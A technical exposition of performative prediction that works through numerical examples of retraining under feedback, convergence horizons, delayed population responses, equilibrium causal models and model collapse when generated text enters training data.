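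A single factor can mislead when predictions affect each other. Suppose a platform predicts the watch time of two videos, and the prediction for one strongly affects the audience of the other. Let x and y be the distances of the two predictions from their stable values, with

x(t + 1) = 0.5x(t) + 2y(t), and y(t + 1) = 0.5y(t).

Hardt shows that a linear system of this kind converges from every starting point exactly when all eigenvalues of its matrix are smaller than 1 in absolute value. Here both eigenvalues are 0.5. From x = 0 and y = 1, the next values of x are 2, 2, 1.5 and 1, and x takes 13 rounds to fall below 0.01. The eigenvalues alone suggest a horizon of seven rounds, but x is still 0.22 after seven rounds. The contraction theorem gives no horizon for this system, because the distance can more than double in one round.

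### Oscillation and divergence

When b is negative, a higher prediction lowers the outcome it predicts, as can happen with traffic forecasts. With a = 0.4 and b = −0.6, the stable point is 0.25, and retraining from 0 gives 0.4, 0.16, 0.304 and 0.2176. The models are too high after an odd number of rounds and too low after an even number, so a reader would draw opposite conclusions about the effect of retraining from a graph of one round and a graph of two. Drawing one more round and averaging the last two models reduces the error. The average of θ(3) and θ(4) is off by 0.011, compared with 0.032 for θ(4) alone.

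At b = −1 the models alternate between 0.4 and 0 forever, without approaching the stable point at 0.2. At b = −1.2 the swings grow by a fifth each round. Positive feedback produces no swings. At b = 1 the prediction rises by 0.4 every round and no stable point exists. Above 1, retraining moves away from the stable point, as it did at b = 1.2. So if |b| ≥ 1 and developers use no regularization, no horizon is long enough to approximate a limit, unless the first model is already at the stable point.

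A discounted sum can still have a sufficient horizon. With b = 1.02 and c = 0.95, the distance grows by 2% per round, but its discounted contribution shrinks by about 3%.

Weak feedback does not guarantee convergence either. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the loss is proportional to yθ, θ must lie between −1 and 1, and the outcome is εθ. The loss is linear in θ, so it has no curvature and the best model is always at one end of the range. Unless θ starts at exactly 0, retraining ends up alternating between 1 and −1, however small ε is.

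In another of their examples, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Retraining with squared loss then makes the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists. The loss is well behaved, but a tiny change in the model near 1/2 reverses the outcome, so the population has no finite sensitivity ε. Decision rules with sharp cutoffs may create similar jumps.

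### Regularized and normalized retraining

Hardt's least-squares model gives an exact formula instead of a bound, and it covers feedback of any strength. Developers add a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. The prediction for each video then follows

θ(t + 1) = (a + bθ(t)) / (1 + δ).

This holds even if deployment changes how often each kind of video appears in the data, as long as no kind disappears. A flexible enough model finds the best prediction for each kind separately, so the frequencies cancel out and do not lengthen the horizon.

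The contraction factor is |b|/(1 + δ), so retraining converges whenever δ exceeds |b| − 1. With a = 0.4 and b = 1.2, retraining without a penalty diverges. With δ = 1, the rule becomes θ(t + 1) = 0.2 + 0.6θ(t). Starting from 0, retraining produces the models 0.2, 0.32, 0.392 and 0.4352, which approach 0.5. The factor is 0.6, so ten rounds again reduce the distance to the limit to less than 1% of its starting value.

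The penalty also changes the limit from −2 to 0.5. Hardt argues that the direction of the limit matters more than its size. With the penalty, if b is the same for all videos, each limit is the same positive multiple of that video's stable signal, the part of watch time that does not depend on the model, so the platform ranks the videos by that signal. Without the penalty, the stable point at b = 1.2 multiplies every signal by −5, which would reverse the ranking.

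If b differs between videos, the penalty can change their order. Suppose one video has a = 0.4 and b = 0.6, and another has a = 0.6 and b = 0.2. Without a penalty their stable predictions are 1 and 0.75, but with δ = 1 they are 0.29 and 0.33. The penalised order agrees with the stable signal here, but the unpenalised system would settle into the opposite order. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that extra regularization can eliminate meaningful equilibria. A modeller therefore has to use the penalty that developers apply, and cannot add one merely to get a finite horizon.

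If only the ranking matters, the platform can instead normalize the predictions, rescaling them all to a fixed overall size before each deployment. Hardt measures progress by the angle between the list of deployed predictions and the list of stable signals. Here a is the overall strength of the stable signal. For any positive b, the tangent of half the angle shrinks each round at least by the factor

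b / (a + b),

unless the first list points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal. The factor is always below 1, so a sufficient horizon exists however strong the feedback is. It can still be long. If b is nine times a, the factor is 0.9, and an initial angle of 90 degrees is guaranteed to fall to 38 degrees after 10 rounds and to about 1 degree after 44. Normalization discards the scale of the predictions, so it doesn't suit a lender that needs an actual probability of default.

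### Finding the stable point from two updates

Hardt also shows that two consecutive updates can reveal the stable point without a long horizon. Without a penalty, subtracting the retraining rule for one round from the rule for the next removes a:

θ(2) − θ(1) = b(θ(1) − θ(0)).

The running example starts with 0, 0.4 and 0.64. The first update is 0.4 and the second is 0.24, so b = 0.24/0.4 = 0.6. Then a = θ(1) − bθ(0) = 0.4, and the stable point is 0.4/(1 − 0.6) = 1. Two rounds are enough to compute the limit exactly, whereas simulation takes ten rounds to come within 1% of it. With a penalty, the ratio of the updates equals b/(1 + δ), so multiplying it by 1 + δ recovers b.

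The method also works when the models diverge. For example, the models 0, 0.4 and 0.88 correctly give b = 1.2 and a stable point of −2. The modeller should therefore check the size of b before treating the result as a forecast.

The method is most sensitive to noise when b is close to 1. If sampling error raises θ(2) from 0.64 to 0.66, the estimate of b rises to 0.65 and the estimated stable point to 1.14. With b = 0.95, the first three models are 0, 0.4 and 0.78, and the stable point is 8. The same error of 0.02 then raises the estimate of b to 1, which implies no stable point. Early updates are the most informative, because later ones shrink while the noise stays the same size.

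Two updates still suffice if b differs between videos but each prediction affects only its own video, because the calculation works for each video separately. But if d parameters can all affect each other, the modeller needs at least d + 1 updates, and the first d must not repeat each other's directions. A model with millions of parameters therefore needs more updates than any organisation will run, unless the feedback has a simpler structure.

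### Feedback that changes over time

The two-update method fails if the feedback changes between the updates. Suppose the running example has reached θ(1) = 0.4 and θ(2) = 0.64 when b falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The next model is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.72. The last two updates are 0.24 and 0.08, so the method estimates b as 0.08/0.24 ≈ 0.33, which is lower than both the old and the new value. It then estimates the stable point as 0.76, but the true one is now 0.8.

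Hardt's general formula explains the error. Without a penalty, it is

θ(3) − θ(2) = b(2)(θ(2) − θ(1)) + (b(2) − b(1))θ(1) + a(2) − a(1),

where b(t) and a(t) are the values in round t. The method assumes that only the first term is present. Here the second term is −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04, which reduces an expected update of 0.12 to 0.08.

A change in the videos themselves can have a similar effect. If b stays at 0.6 but a rises from 0.4 to 0.45, the next model is 0.834. The method then estimates b as 0.81 and the stable point as 1.65, when the true values are 0.6 and 1.125. A third update provides a partial check. If the coefficients are constant, every pair of consecutive updates has the same ratio, so a change in the ratio that is too large to be noise is a warning sign.

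The horizon formula still holds in a weaker form. If |b(t)|/(1 + δ) never exceeds some number q below 1, the gap between two retraining paths with different first models is multiplied by at most q each round, however a(t) varies. A modeller can therefore use q in place of ρ to decide how long an early intervention matters, but the models need not approach a fixed limit. For example, if b = 0.6 and a alternates between 0.4 and 0.2 from round to round, retraining settles into a cycle between 0.6875 and 0.8125. A longer graph does not remove this cycle, so the answer depends on which phase the horizon ends in.

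### Stable points outside the contracting case

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when ρ is above 1, even an approximately stable point is PPAD-hard to find. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution but for which computer scientists know no efficient general method. The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. The difficulty begins just above 1. For an accuracy of 0.001, there are hard cases with ρ no greater than about 1.07, even with a squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model.

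This is compatible with Hardt's two-update method. Hardt lets the predictions take any value, so the stable point solves a system of linear equations. In the hard linear cases, each parameter must stay between 0 and 1, and much of the difficulty is working out which parameters end up at 0 or 1.

Another result holds without any conjecture about efficient algorithms. It applies to methods that can learn about the system only by deploying a model and observing which model retraining returns. However such a method chooses which models to deploy, the number of deployments it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of parameters, even for a fixed accuracy and ρ only slightly above 1.

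A narrow range of ρ separates the easy cases from the hard ones. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for ρ up to 1 plus a margin proportional to the fourth power of the desired accuracy. At ρ = 1, where ordinary retraining may oscillate forever, Halpern iteration reaches the desired accuracy in a number of steps proportional to 1 divided by that accuracy. It mixes each retrained model with the starting model, giving the starting model less weight over time.

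These algorithms deploy different models than ordinary retraining would. They can find a stable point that an organisation using ordinary retraining may never get near, so they do not give a horizon for its graph. The hardness results concern worst cases, and a particular system with ρ above 1 may still settle quickly, as the two-video system did in 13 rounds.

### Replacing the unrolled graph by an equilibrium model

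Solving θ = a + bθ gives the limit without unrolling. The equation is a small equilibrium model, which has a single slice whose arrows may form a loop, so the modeller does not need to choose a horizon.

An equilibrium model leaves out the path to equilibrium, so it does not show how much harm occurs before the system settles. That harm also depends on the first model and on how retraining proceeds. An equilibrium model also cannot represent the temporary effect of replacing the model for one round, because that effect is zero in the limit. *Modifying causal models to distinguish between transient and lasting causal effects* (2026) describes a related result by Weinberger that holding a variable at a chosen value can lead to a different equilibrium than letting it settle through its own dynamics, and that the two equilibria can differ in which variables determine which others.

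A causal graph of a settled system can mispredict the effect of even a permanent intervention. Dash (2003), in *Caveats for Causal Reasoning with Equilibrium Models*, objects that modellers often build such a graph and then intervene on it, whereas in reality the intervention comes first and disturbs the system, which then settles again. Dash proves that the two orders do not always give the same result.

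For example, suppose a bank's default rate, in per cent, is 9 − 0.5c, where c is its approval cutoff in points above some baseline. After each round, the bank raises the cutoff by one point for each percentage point of defaults above 5%. The cutoff settles at 8 and the default rate at 5%. If riskier applicants arrive and the default rate becomes 10 − 0.5c, the cutoff settles at 10 and the default rate returns to 5%. Records from settled periods therefore show different cutoffs with the same default rate, and a graph fitted to them would show no effect of the cutoff on defaults. But fixing the cutoff at 4 for the original applicants would raise the default rate to 7%.

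Some interventions leave no equilibrium. If a guarantor covered enough losses to hold the bank's recorded default rate at 6%, the bank would raise its cutoff by one point every round indefinitely. Dash finds the same kind of instability in a model of gas under a movable piston, where fixing the force on the bottom of the piston removes the equilibrium. The dynamic graph shows this risk because the intervention breaks its only feedback loop.

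*Learning Why Things Change* (2012) restates two conditions from Dash for identifying risky cases. A variable is self-regulating if its own value directly affects how fast it changes, and interventions on such a variable are safe. If a variable is not self-regulating and feedback runs through it, some intervention will give a wrong answer. Retraining from scratch is self-regulating because the model in the running example changes by 0.4 − 0.4θ per round. The bank's cutoff is not, because it changes by the default rate minus 5 and so affects its own change only through the default rate.

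*Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (2020) argues that the equilibrium equations themselves are sound. The bank's system has two equations. The first sets the default rate to 9 − 0.5c, where c is the cutoff, and the second, which belongs to the cutoff, requires the default rate to be 5%. Fixing the cutoff at 4 deletes the second equation, and the first then gives the correct default rate, 9 − 0.5 × 4 = 7%. On this account, the error arises when a modeller uses the equations to draw a graph of the independences in the settled system and then treats that graph as causal. *Interpretable Causal Graphical Models for Equilibrium Systems with Confounding* (2026) constructs another kind of graph, on which an intervention gives the same result as it does on the equilibrium equations.

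The reply helps a modeller who knows the equations and which variable each belongs to, but is less useful to one who has only records of a settled system. Voortman, Dash and Druzdzel (2010) conclude in *Learning Causal Models That Make Correct Manipulation Predictions With Time Series Data* that Dash's result makes most existing algorithms for learning causal graphs unreliable for predicting the effects of interventions.

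An equilibrium model leaves out the rounds before the system settles, but records from those rounds can supply the missing information. When riskier applicants arrive at the bank, the cutoff moves from 8 to 9 and then 9.5, while the default rate falls from 6% to 5.5% and then 5.25%. If the applicants do not change again during these rounds, the bank can infer from the records that each extra point on the cutoff lowers the default rate by half a percentage point.

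## What proofs about delayed responses say about the Markov order

The contraction theorem assumes that people finish reacting to a model before developers train the next one. If people are still reacting, part of each round's data reflects older models. A graph in which each model depends only on the one before it may then misrepresent whether and how fast retraining converges. Most proofs about such delays keep the Markov order at one by adding variables to each slice, though they add different variables.

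### The previous distribution as part of the slice

Brown and colleagues use a transition map that determines each new data distribution from the previous one and the deployed model. A single constant, the joint sensitivity ε, limits the influence of both. If two previous distributions are a distance w apart and the deployed models are d apart, the next distributions are at most ε(w + d) apart.

When ε is below 1, repeatedly deploying the same model brings the population to a single settled distribution, whatever its starting state. Without that condition, the population might alternate between two distributions forever, even though the model stays the same. Brown and colleagues call an equilibrium consisting of a model and its settled distribution a stable pair.

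The condition for convergence follows in two steps. Take two retraining paths whose latest distributions are a distance w apart.

1. The models that developers fit to them are at most (β/γ)w apart, by the same argument as in the contraction theorem.
2. The next distributions are therefore at most εw + ε(β/γ)w apart.

If the contraction factor ε(1 + β/γ) is below 1, there is exactly one stable pair and retraining converges to it. In the memoryless theorem, the factor is εβ/γ, so memory adds ε. When β = γ, this lowers the bound on the sensitivity ε from 1 to 1/2. With finite samples, Brown and colleagues require the factor to be below 1/2 instead of 1.

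### How a mild response can build up

An example by Brown and colleagues shows that the stricter condition is necessary. The outcome is y(t) = 1 + εy(t − 1) + εθ(t), the loss is squared error, and no model may be below 1. Least squares returns the latest outcome, so

θ(t + 1) = 1 + 2εθ(t).

With ε = 0.6, retraining from 1 produces 2.2, 3.64 and 5.368. Each step is 1.2 times as large as the one before, so retraining diverges even though εβ/γ is 0.6, which satisfies the memoryless condition for convergence.

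The reason is that one round shows only part of the response. If the platform raises its model by 1 and leaves it there, the outcome rises by 0.6 in the first round, another 0.36 in the second and 0.216 in the third. Over all rounds, the increases add up to 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. A fixed model θ leads to a settled outcome of 2.5 + 1.5θ, which is higher than θ for every allowed model, so no stable pair exists, as Brown and colleagues point out in a talk on the paper. With ε = 0.4, the total response is only 0.67, and retraining converges to a stable pair at 5.

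In general, the settled distribution has a sensitivity of at most ε/(1 − ε). Substituting this bound into the memoryless condition gives ε/(1 − ε) × β/γ < 1, which is the same as ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. The memoryless theorem is therefore right about convergence in this example if the modeller measures the response after people have settled, but it overstates the speed. At ε = 0.4 it gives a factor of 0.67, while the distance to the stable pair shrinks by a factor of 0.8.

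### Groups with different delays

Now suppose that the video platform's audience consists of three equal groups. The first reacts to the current model, the second to the previous model and the third to the one before that. This is a case of what Brown and colleagues call "k groups respond slowly", in which group j reacts to the model from j − 1 rounds ago. The running example becomes

θ(t + 1) = 0.4 + 0.2θ(t) + 0.2θ(t − 1) + 0.2θ(t − 2).

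A graph that contains only the models has order k for k groups, so order three here. Brown and colleagues make it first-order by adding one distribution per group to each slice. In each round, the first group responds to the new model, and every other group takes the distribution that the group ahead of it had in the previous round.

The stable point is still 1, because the delays make no difference once all recent models are equal. The delays slow convergence. If all earlier models were 0, the distance to the stable point starts at 1 and falls to 0.6, 0.52, 0.424 and 0.309 over the next four rounds. In the long run it shrinks by a factor of about 0.78 per round, the largest root of x³ = 0.2(x² + x + 1). The distance takes 19 rounds to fall below 1% of its initial value, compared with 10 when everyone responds at once. A modeller who draws a first-order graph and assigns the whole 0.6 to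 the latest model expects 0.6% of the initial distance to remain after ten rounds, but 7% actually remains.

Deleting the two older arrows without reassigning their weight is worse, because the rule then becomes θ(t + 1) = 0.4 + 0.2θ(t), which converges to 0.5, half the correct value.

The delays also change when an intervention has its largest effect. If the platform raises its model by 1 for a single round, the next four models rise by 0.2, 0.24, 0.288 and 0.146, so the effect peaks in the third round. With immediate responses, the effect is largest in the first round, at 0.6, and then fades.

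The general theorem does not cover this case because a distribution passes from one group to the next unchanged, so the transition map has no joint sensitivity below 1. Brown and colleagues prove separately that retraining converges whenever εβ/γ is below 1, where ε is now the sensitivity of each group's response to the model it reacts to. The convergence condition is therefore the same with these delays as in the memoryless case.

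However, the published theorem gives the wrong convergence rate, k(1 − εβ/γ)^t, which is 3 × 0.4^t in this example. That rate would put the error below 1% after seven rounds, when it is really 15%, and would mean that stronger feedback speeds up convergence. The inequalities in the proof support a different rate, in which the largest error in any block of k rounds is at most εβ/γ times the largest error in the previous block. For the three groups, this guarantees an error below 1% from round 28, nine rounds after the error actually falls below that level.

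### A population that adjusts a little each round

When the update share m is the same in every round, Brown and colleagues call the response geometric decay. Let m = 0.25, and suppose that the audience has settled under a first model of 0. From θ(1) = 0.4 onwards, the rule is

θ(t + 1) = 0.75θ(t) + 0.25(0.4 + 0.6θ(t)) = 0.1 + 0.9θ(t).

The contraction factor is 1 − m(1 − b) = 0.9, and the error falls below 1% after 40 rounds.

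The single sensitivity constant is too coarse for this case. The next distribution depends on the previous one with a weight of 0.75 and on the model with a weight of 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. Joint sensitivity must cover the larger weight, so ε = 0.75 and the theorem's factor is 1.5. Because this is above 1, the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence, although retraining does converge. If h is the sensitivity to the previous distribution and r is the sensitivity to the model, the same two steps as before give a factor of h + rβ/γ. Here that is 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9, which is the exact convergence factor.

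In terms of the deployed models alone, the rule is

θ(t + 1) = 0.4 + 0.6 × (0.25θ(t) + 0.1875θ(t − 1) + 0.1406θ(t − 2) + …),

and the sum never ends. Keeping k lags omits a weight of 0.75^k, so 17 lags are needed to bring the omitted weight below 1%. If the modeller simply deletes the older arrows, three lags give a limit of 0.61, ten lags give 0.92 and 17 lags give 0.99, where the correct value is 1.

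Adding the mean outcome as a variable makes a first-order graph exact. The rule 0.1 + 0.9θ(t) omits this variable, so it works only while the model equals the mean outcome. Least squares sets each new model equal to the latest mean outcome, but an intervention or random errors in training can make the two differ. Without an intervention, θ(2) = 0.46 and θ(3) = 0.514. If the platform deploys 0 instead of θ(2), three quarters of the audience stay as they were, and the next model is 0.75 × 0.46 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.445. The rule gives 0.1, which overstates the effect of the intervention by a factor of six.

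The table compares the three kinds of response for b = 0.6. In each case, the audience has settled under a first model of 0. The last column gives the share of a one-round model change's total effect on later models that appears in the first three.

| Response | Mean delay in rounds | Rounds until error is below 1% | Sum of errors over all rounds | Effect within three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
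| Everyone at once | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 78% |
| Three groups | 1 | 19 | 4 | 49% |
| A quarter each round | 3 | 40 | 7 | 27% |

In all three cases, the total effect of the one-round change is 1.5 times the size of the change. Delays spread this effect over more rounds, so a short graph leaves out more of it.

The sum of errors is (1 + b × mean delay)/(1 − b), so it depends on the average delay but not on how delays vary around it. A modeller who needs only this total can use the average delay and doesn't need the full Markov order.

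### Waiting for people to settle

Developers can also deal with memory by retraining less often. In delayed retraining, as Brown and colleagues define it, developers keep a model in use until the data have almost stopped changing before training the next one. If each slice covers the whole period between two trainings, the population has nearly settled by the end of the slice. The plain distribution map then applies, and the Markov order is one.

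With three groups, developers retrain after every third round. Each retraining multiplies the error by 0.6, so the error falls below 1% after ten retrainings. The tenth model goes into use in round 28. Retraining every round reaches the same accuracy in round 19 but requires 19 trainings. Brown and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulation of loan applicants, except when the applicants responded very strongly. In the three-group case, waiting also raises the sum of errors from 4 to 5.5, because the early, inaccurate models stay in use longer.

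When the population never settles completely, developers have to decide how long to wait before retraining. With m = 0.25 and five rounds between trainings, the error falls below 1% after 13 trainings, in round 61. Retraining every round takes 40 trainings but reaches that level sooner, in round 40.

For a tolerance η, the general bounds are O(log 1/η) rounds for ordinary retraining and O(log² 1/η) for delayed retraining. The logarithm is squared because both the number of trainings and the wait before each one grow with log 1/η. Tightening the tolerance from 1% to 0.01% doubles the first bound and quadruples the second. With k groups, the wait is always k rounds, so the number of rounds is proportional to log 1/η for both methods.

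In theory, delayed retraining has a stricter condition than ordinary retraining, ε/(1 − ε) < γ/(2β). When β = γ, ε must be below 1/3 instead of 1/2. The extra factor of 2 allows for people who have not quite settled. Developers also need to know ε, or the number of groups, to decide how long to wait.

Even if the platform knows the stable point in advance, it still has to wait for people to adapt. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a model chosen for the settled population is not the best one while people are still adapting. If the platform immediately deployed the stable model, which predicts 1, with m = 0.25 and a starting mean outcome of 0.4, the mean outcome would take 15 rounds to come within 0.01 of the prediction.

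### When delays prevent divergence

With negative feedback, slow responses can make retraining converge when it would otherwise diverge. For example, if everyone responds at once to a traffic forecast with a = 0.4 and b = −1.2, its swings around the stable point of 0.18 grow each round.

With three equal groups, each model affects only a third of the drivers at first, and the rule is

θ(t + 1) = 0.4 − 0.4(θ(t) + θ(t − 1) + θ(t − 2)).

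Starting from 0, the models are now 0.4, 0.24, 0.144, 0.086 and 0.212, and they converge to 0.18. With three equal groups, retraining converges for any b between −3 and 1. Under geometric decay with m = 0.25, the factor is 1 − 0.25 × 2.2 = 0.45, so retraining converges even faster.

Developers would lose this benefit if they retrained only after all three groups had caught up. Each new model would again be 0.4 − 1.2 times the old one, and retraining would diverge. A modeller who simplifies the graph to order one in effect assumes that all the groups have caught up, and so wrongly predicts divergence.

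Averaging across groups stabilises the system. If all drivers reacted exactly one round late, the swings would still grow, but more slowly. Slow responses also do not help when b is above 1, because every group then pushes the model in the same direction.

### Memory in individual records

In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) put the memory into individual data points instead of the distribution. In each round, the developers receive one data point or a small batch and move the model by one gradient step. The next data point depends on the previous one and on the deployed model. In their lending example, a random subset of applicants learns about the current model in each round and adjusts part of the way towards the best response. The bank then samples one applicant. The process is first-order only if the slice contains the current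 data of every applicant, so a first-order model needs a slice that grows with the population.

Li and Wai prove convergence when ε is below γ/β, which has the same form as the memoryless condition. Their ε is the sensitivity of the settled distribution, whereas the ε of Brown and colleagues limits the change in one round. When the one-round ε is converted to a settled sensitivity of ε/(1 − ε), the convergence condition of Brown and colleagues agrees with Li and Wai's.

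The speed of convergence differs much more. Developers shrink the gradient steps over time to remove the noise from individual data points, and the expected squared distance to the stable point then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds. Halving the typical distance therefore takes about four times as many rounds, whereas in the examples above each round removes a fixed share of the error.

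The error bound depends on memory through the mixing time, which is how long the data take to stop depending on their starting state under a fixed model. A longer mixing time raises the bound and requires smaller initial steps. Slow responses can also reduce noise. In one of Li and Wai's examples, each data point is a weighted average, with weight 1 − m on the previous point and m on a new random draw. Under a fixed model, the variance settles at m/(2 − m) times that of a single draw, or one seventh for m = 0.25.

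### Memory when the aim is the best model

The goal of ordinary retraining is a stable pair, which may not have the lowest long-run loss. In the example with ε = 0.6, no stable pair exists, but one model is still best. The settled outcome exceeds the prediction by 2.5 + 0.5θ, so the lowest allowed model, θ = 1, has the smallest error.

Ray, Ratliff and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Dependent Risk Minimization in Geometrically Decaying Dynamic Environments*, look for this kind of optimum under geometric decay. Their proof bounds the error from estimating the gradient on a population that is still adjusting, when developers need the gradient for the settled one. If developers observe only the loss, the number of samples they need grows with the square of the number of parameters and the inverse square of the desired accuracy. Apart from logarithmic factors, this is the best possible rate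 for methods that observe one loss value at a time, even when the population has no memory. Geometric decay therefore adds little to the number of samples, but only if the loss in the settled state is strongly convex.

*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) allows the new distribution to depend on the previous one in more general ways. Its method assumes that the population follows a known type of distribution with a limited number of parameters, such as a normal distribution. The slice then needs to contain only those parameters, so a first-order graph is much smaller than one with every person's data. First order is too low if the parameters omit something that affects the next round. For example, if a population consists of three groups with different delays, its overall mean does not determine what happens next.

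### Separate constants for the model and the past

*Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to systems that choose actions, such as recommending a video, instead of making predictions. A policy is the system's rule for choosing actions, and the environment is how users react to those actions and what rewards follow. The environment in each round depends on the deployed policy and on the previous environment. As with h and r above, Rank and colleagues measure the two influences separately, using ι for the policy and ε for the previous environment.

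The proofs require a penalty that keeps successive policies from differing too much. The penalty that guarantees convergence is proportional to 1/(1 − ε), so it is five times as large at ε = 0.9 as at ε = 0.5. For delayed retraining, it is also proportional to ι. Delaying retraining therefore allows a smaller penalty when users respond weakly to the policy, and a smaller penalty keeps the stable policy closer to the original goal.

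Waiting wastes data if developers train only on the last round before each retraining. Rank and colleagues propose mixed delayed retraining, which pools samples from several deployments of the same policy. When the environment changes slowly, older samples are still nearly correct. For n deployments, the number of samples required per deployment, relative to ordinary delayed retraining, is

(v − 1)v^(n − 1) / (v^n − 1),

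where developers choose a number v above 1/ε. With five deployments, ε = 0.75 and v = 1.5, this is 38%. With ε = 0.95 and v = 1.1, it is 24%. A long memory slows the environment's response but makes old samples more useful.

### Data that depend on the whole history

All these results assume that the population gradually forgets old models. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) drops this assumption. The data in round t may depend in any way on all the models from θ(1) to θ(t), as when years of recommendations shape a listener's taste in music. There may then be no finite Markov order that suffices, and the settled distribution may not exist.

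Farina and Perdomo prove that no-regret algorithms produce a stable sequence of models, meaning that in the long run no fixed model would have had a lower average loss on the data that appeared. The regret after T rounds is the total loss of the deployed models minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. An algorithm has no regret if its regret divided by T tends to zero whatever data arrive. The proof compares each sampled loss with its expected value given everything that happened before. These differences average out to zero however the history shaped the data.

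Retraining on all data so far has no regret if the loss is strongly convex. With squared loss and outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, the expected average excess loss is at most (ln T + 1)/T. This bound falls below 0.01 after 764 rounds, regardless of the population's memory.

Retraining on only the latest data does not always qualify. In the earlier example, where the outcome is 1 after a low prediction and 0 after a high one, this method's predictions alternate between 0 and 1, and its loss is 1 in every round. A constant prediction of 1/2 would have a loss of 1/4 on the same data. With retraining on all past data, the predictions approach 1/2 and the average loss approaches 1/4.

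A stable sequence is a much weaker result than a stable pair, because neither the models nor the population need converge. The guarantee concerns an average over T rounds, which can stay low despite a period of heavy losses, so it does not limit the error in any particular round. Nor does it make the 764 rounds a horizon after which the system has settled.

Farina and Perdomo also evaluate the fixed model on data that the other models produced, although deploying it from the start might have led to different data. A platform can have a stable sequence even if its recommendations have gradually narrowed its listeners' tastes, because its models predict those narrow tastes well. To find out what listeners would have chosen under another model, a modeller still has to specify how the population responds to past models and how far back those effects go.

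## How the choice of training data changes the memory and the horizon

Training on old records adds memory to the graph even if people react to each model immediately, so the choice of training data affects both the Markov order and the horizon.

### The arrows that each rule adds

A batch is the set of records from one round. Developers can train the next model on the latest batch, on a sliding window of the last w batches, or on everything collected so far.

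| Training data | Batches with an arrow into θ(t + 1) | Markov order in the models alone | Extra content that makes the order one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest round | t | 1 | None |
| Last w rounds | t − w + 1 to t | w | The w − 1 older batches |
| All rounds | 0 to t | t + 1, so it grows every round | The pooled data |

With a sliding window, the slice has to record the batches separately so that developers know which one to drop next. If the pool keeps everything, the batches don't need dates, and the arrow from R(t − 1) to R(t) represents all the memory.

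In the running example, a window of three equal batches gives the same equation as an audience of three equal groups with different delays. Both put a weight of 0.2 on each of the last three models. A modeller cannot distinguish the two systems using only the sequence of models, but can do so using the outcomes in each round, because with a window the mean outcome depends only on the current model. The difference matters if developers switch to training only on the latest round, which removes the memory created by a window but not the memory created by an audience.

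### A fixed share of generated text

Language models have a similar feedback loop when text from earlier models enters the training data of later ones. In Hardt's analysis, a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in each context. A share λ of each new training set comes from the latest model, and the rest is real text. If training fits the data exactly, the next model's probabilities are

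P(t + 1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t),

where P* stands for the probabilities in real text. This is a first-order process with a contraction factor of λ, so a fraction λ^t of the error, P(t) − P*, remains after t rounds. At λ = 0.5, the error falls below 1% of its initial size after seven rounds.

The share of real text can also shrink over time. Hardt proves that if every round includes some generated text, the error tends to zero exactly when the real shares of all rounds add up to infinity. With shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error after t rounds is 1/(t + 1) of its initial value, so it tends to zero. With shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, it tends to half its initial value.

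### A pool that keeps everything

Now suppose that developers discard nothing and add r units of real text and g units of generated text in every round. The current model already matches the pool, so text generated by that model leaves the pool's probabilities unchanged. Only the real text reduces the error:

P(t + 1) − P* = (1 − r/N(t + 1)) × (P(t) − P*),

where N(t + 1) is the size of the pool after the additions. This first-order process has the same transition in every round if each slice includes the pool size. For example, if r = g and the initial pool is as large as one round's additions, the error shrinks by factors of 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 9/10 in the first four rounds.

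Hardt shows that the error eventually falls in proportion to t^(−r/(r + g)). In this example the exponent is −1/2, so halving the error takes about four times as many rounds. After seven rounds, 39% of the initial error remains. Reaching 1% takes about 12,700 rounds, compared with seven when developers train only on a fresh half-and-half mix.

Keeping old data and training on generated text both contribute to the delay. If developers added only real text to the same initial pool, the error would fall to 1% after 99 rounds. If they discarded the pool and trained only on new real text, the error would disappear in one round. When nine tenths of the new text is generated, the error takes 44 rounds to reach 1% if developers train only on each round's new text, and more than 10^20 rounds if they keep adding to the pool.

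Cumulative error has no horizon in this setting, because the exponent r/(r + g) is never above 1 and the sum of the errors over all rounds is therefore infinite. With the fresh mix at λ = 0.5, the sum is only twice the initial error. A pool can also converge geometrically if the additions grow quickly enough. If the pool doubles every round and half of each addition is real, new real text always makes up a quarter of the pool, and the error falls below 1% after 17 rounds.

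The model and the pool size are not enough to predict the effect of an intervention. If r = g = 1 and the initial pool has two units, the pool contains 20 units after nine rounds, and the next round raises it to 22. If developers deploy a substitute model for that round only, it supplies one of the 22 units. The formula above would give the substitute a weight of 21/22, because it assumes that the deployed model matches the old pool. A graph for interventions therefore needs a separate node for the pool's probabilities.

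These results assume exact fitting and no sampling noise. The pool result also requires every batch to cover the same contexts in the same proportions. If all new text on some topic is generated, r is zero for that topic, and the error there never shrinks. The fixed-share result allows the frequencies of contexts to change, as long as every context remains in the data with the same share of real text.

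### What finite samples change

Without real text or sampling noise, the model in Hardt's analysis never changes. With finite samples, each round adds a random error that later models inherit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares the consequences for linear regression when all data after the first round are generated. Let v be the expected test error of the first fit. After n fits, the expected error is:

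- v × n if each batch replaces the one before it.
- v × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) if developers still discard old data but draw n batches' worth from the latest model for the nth fit.
- v × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) if they keep every batch.

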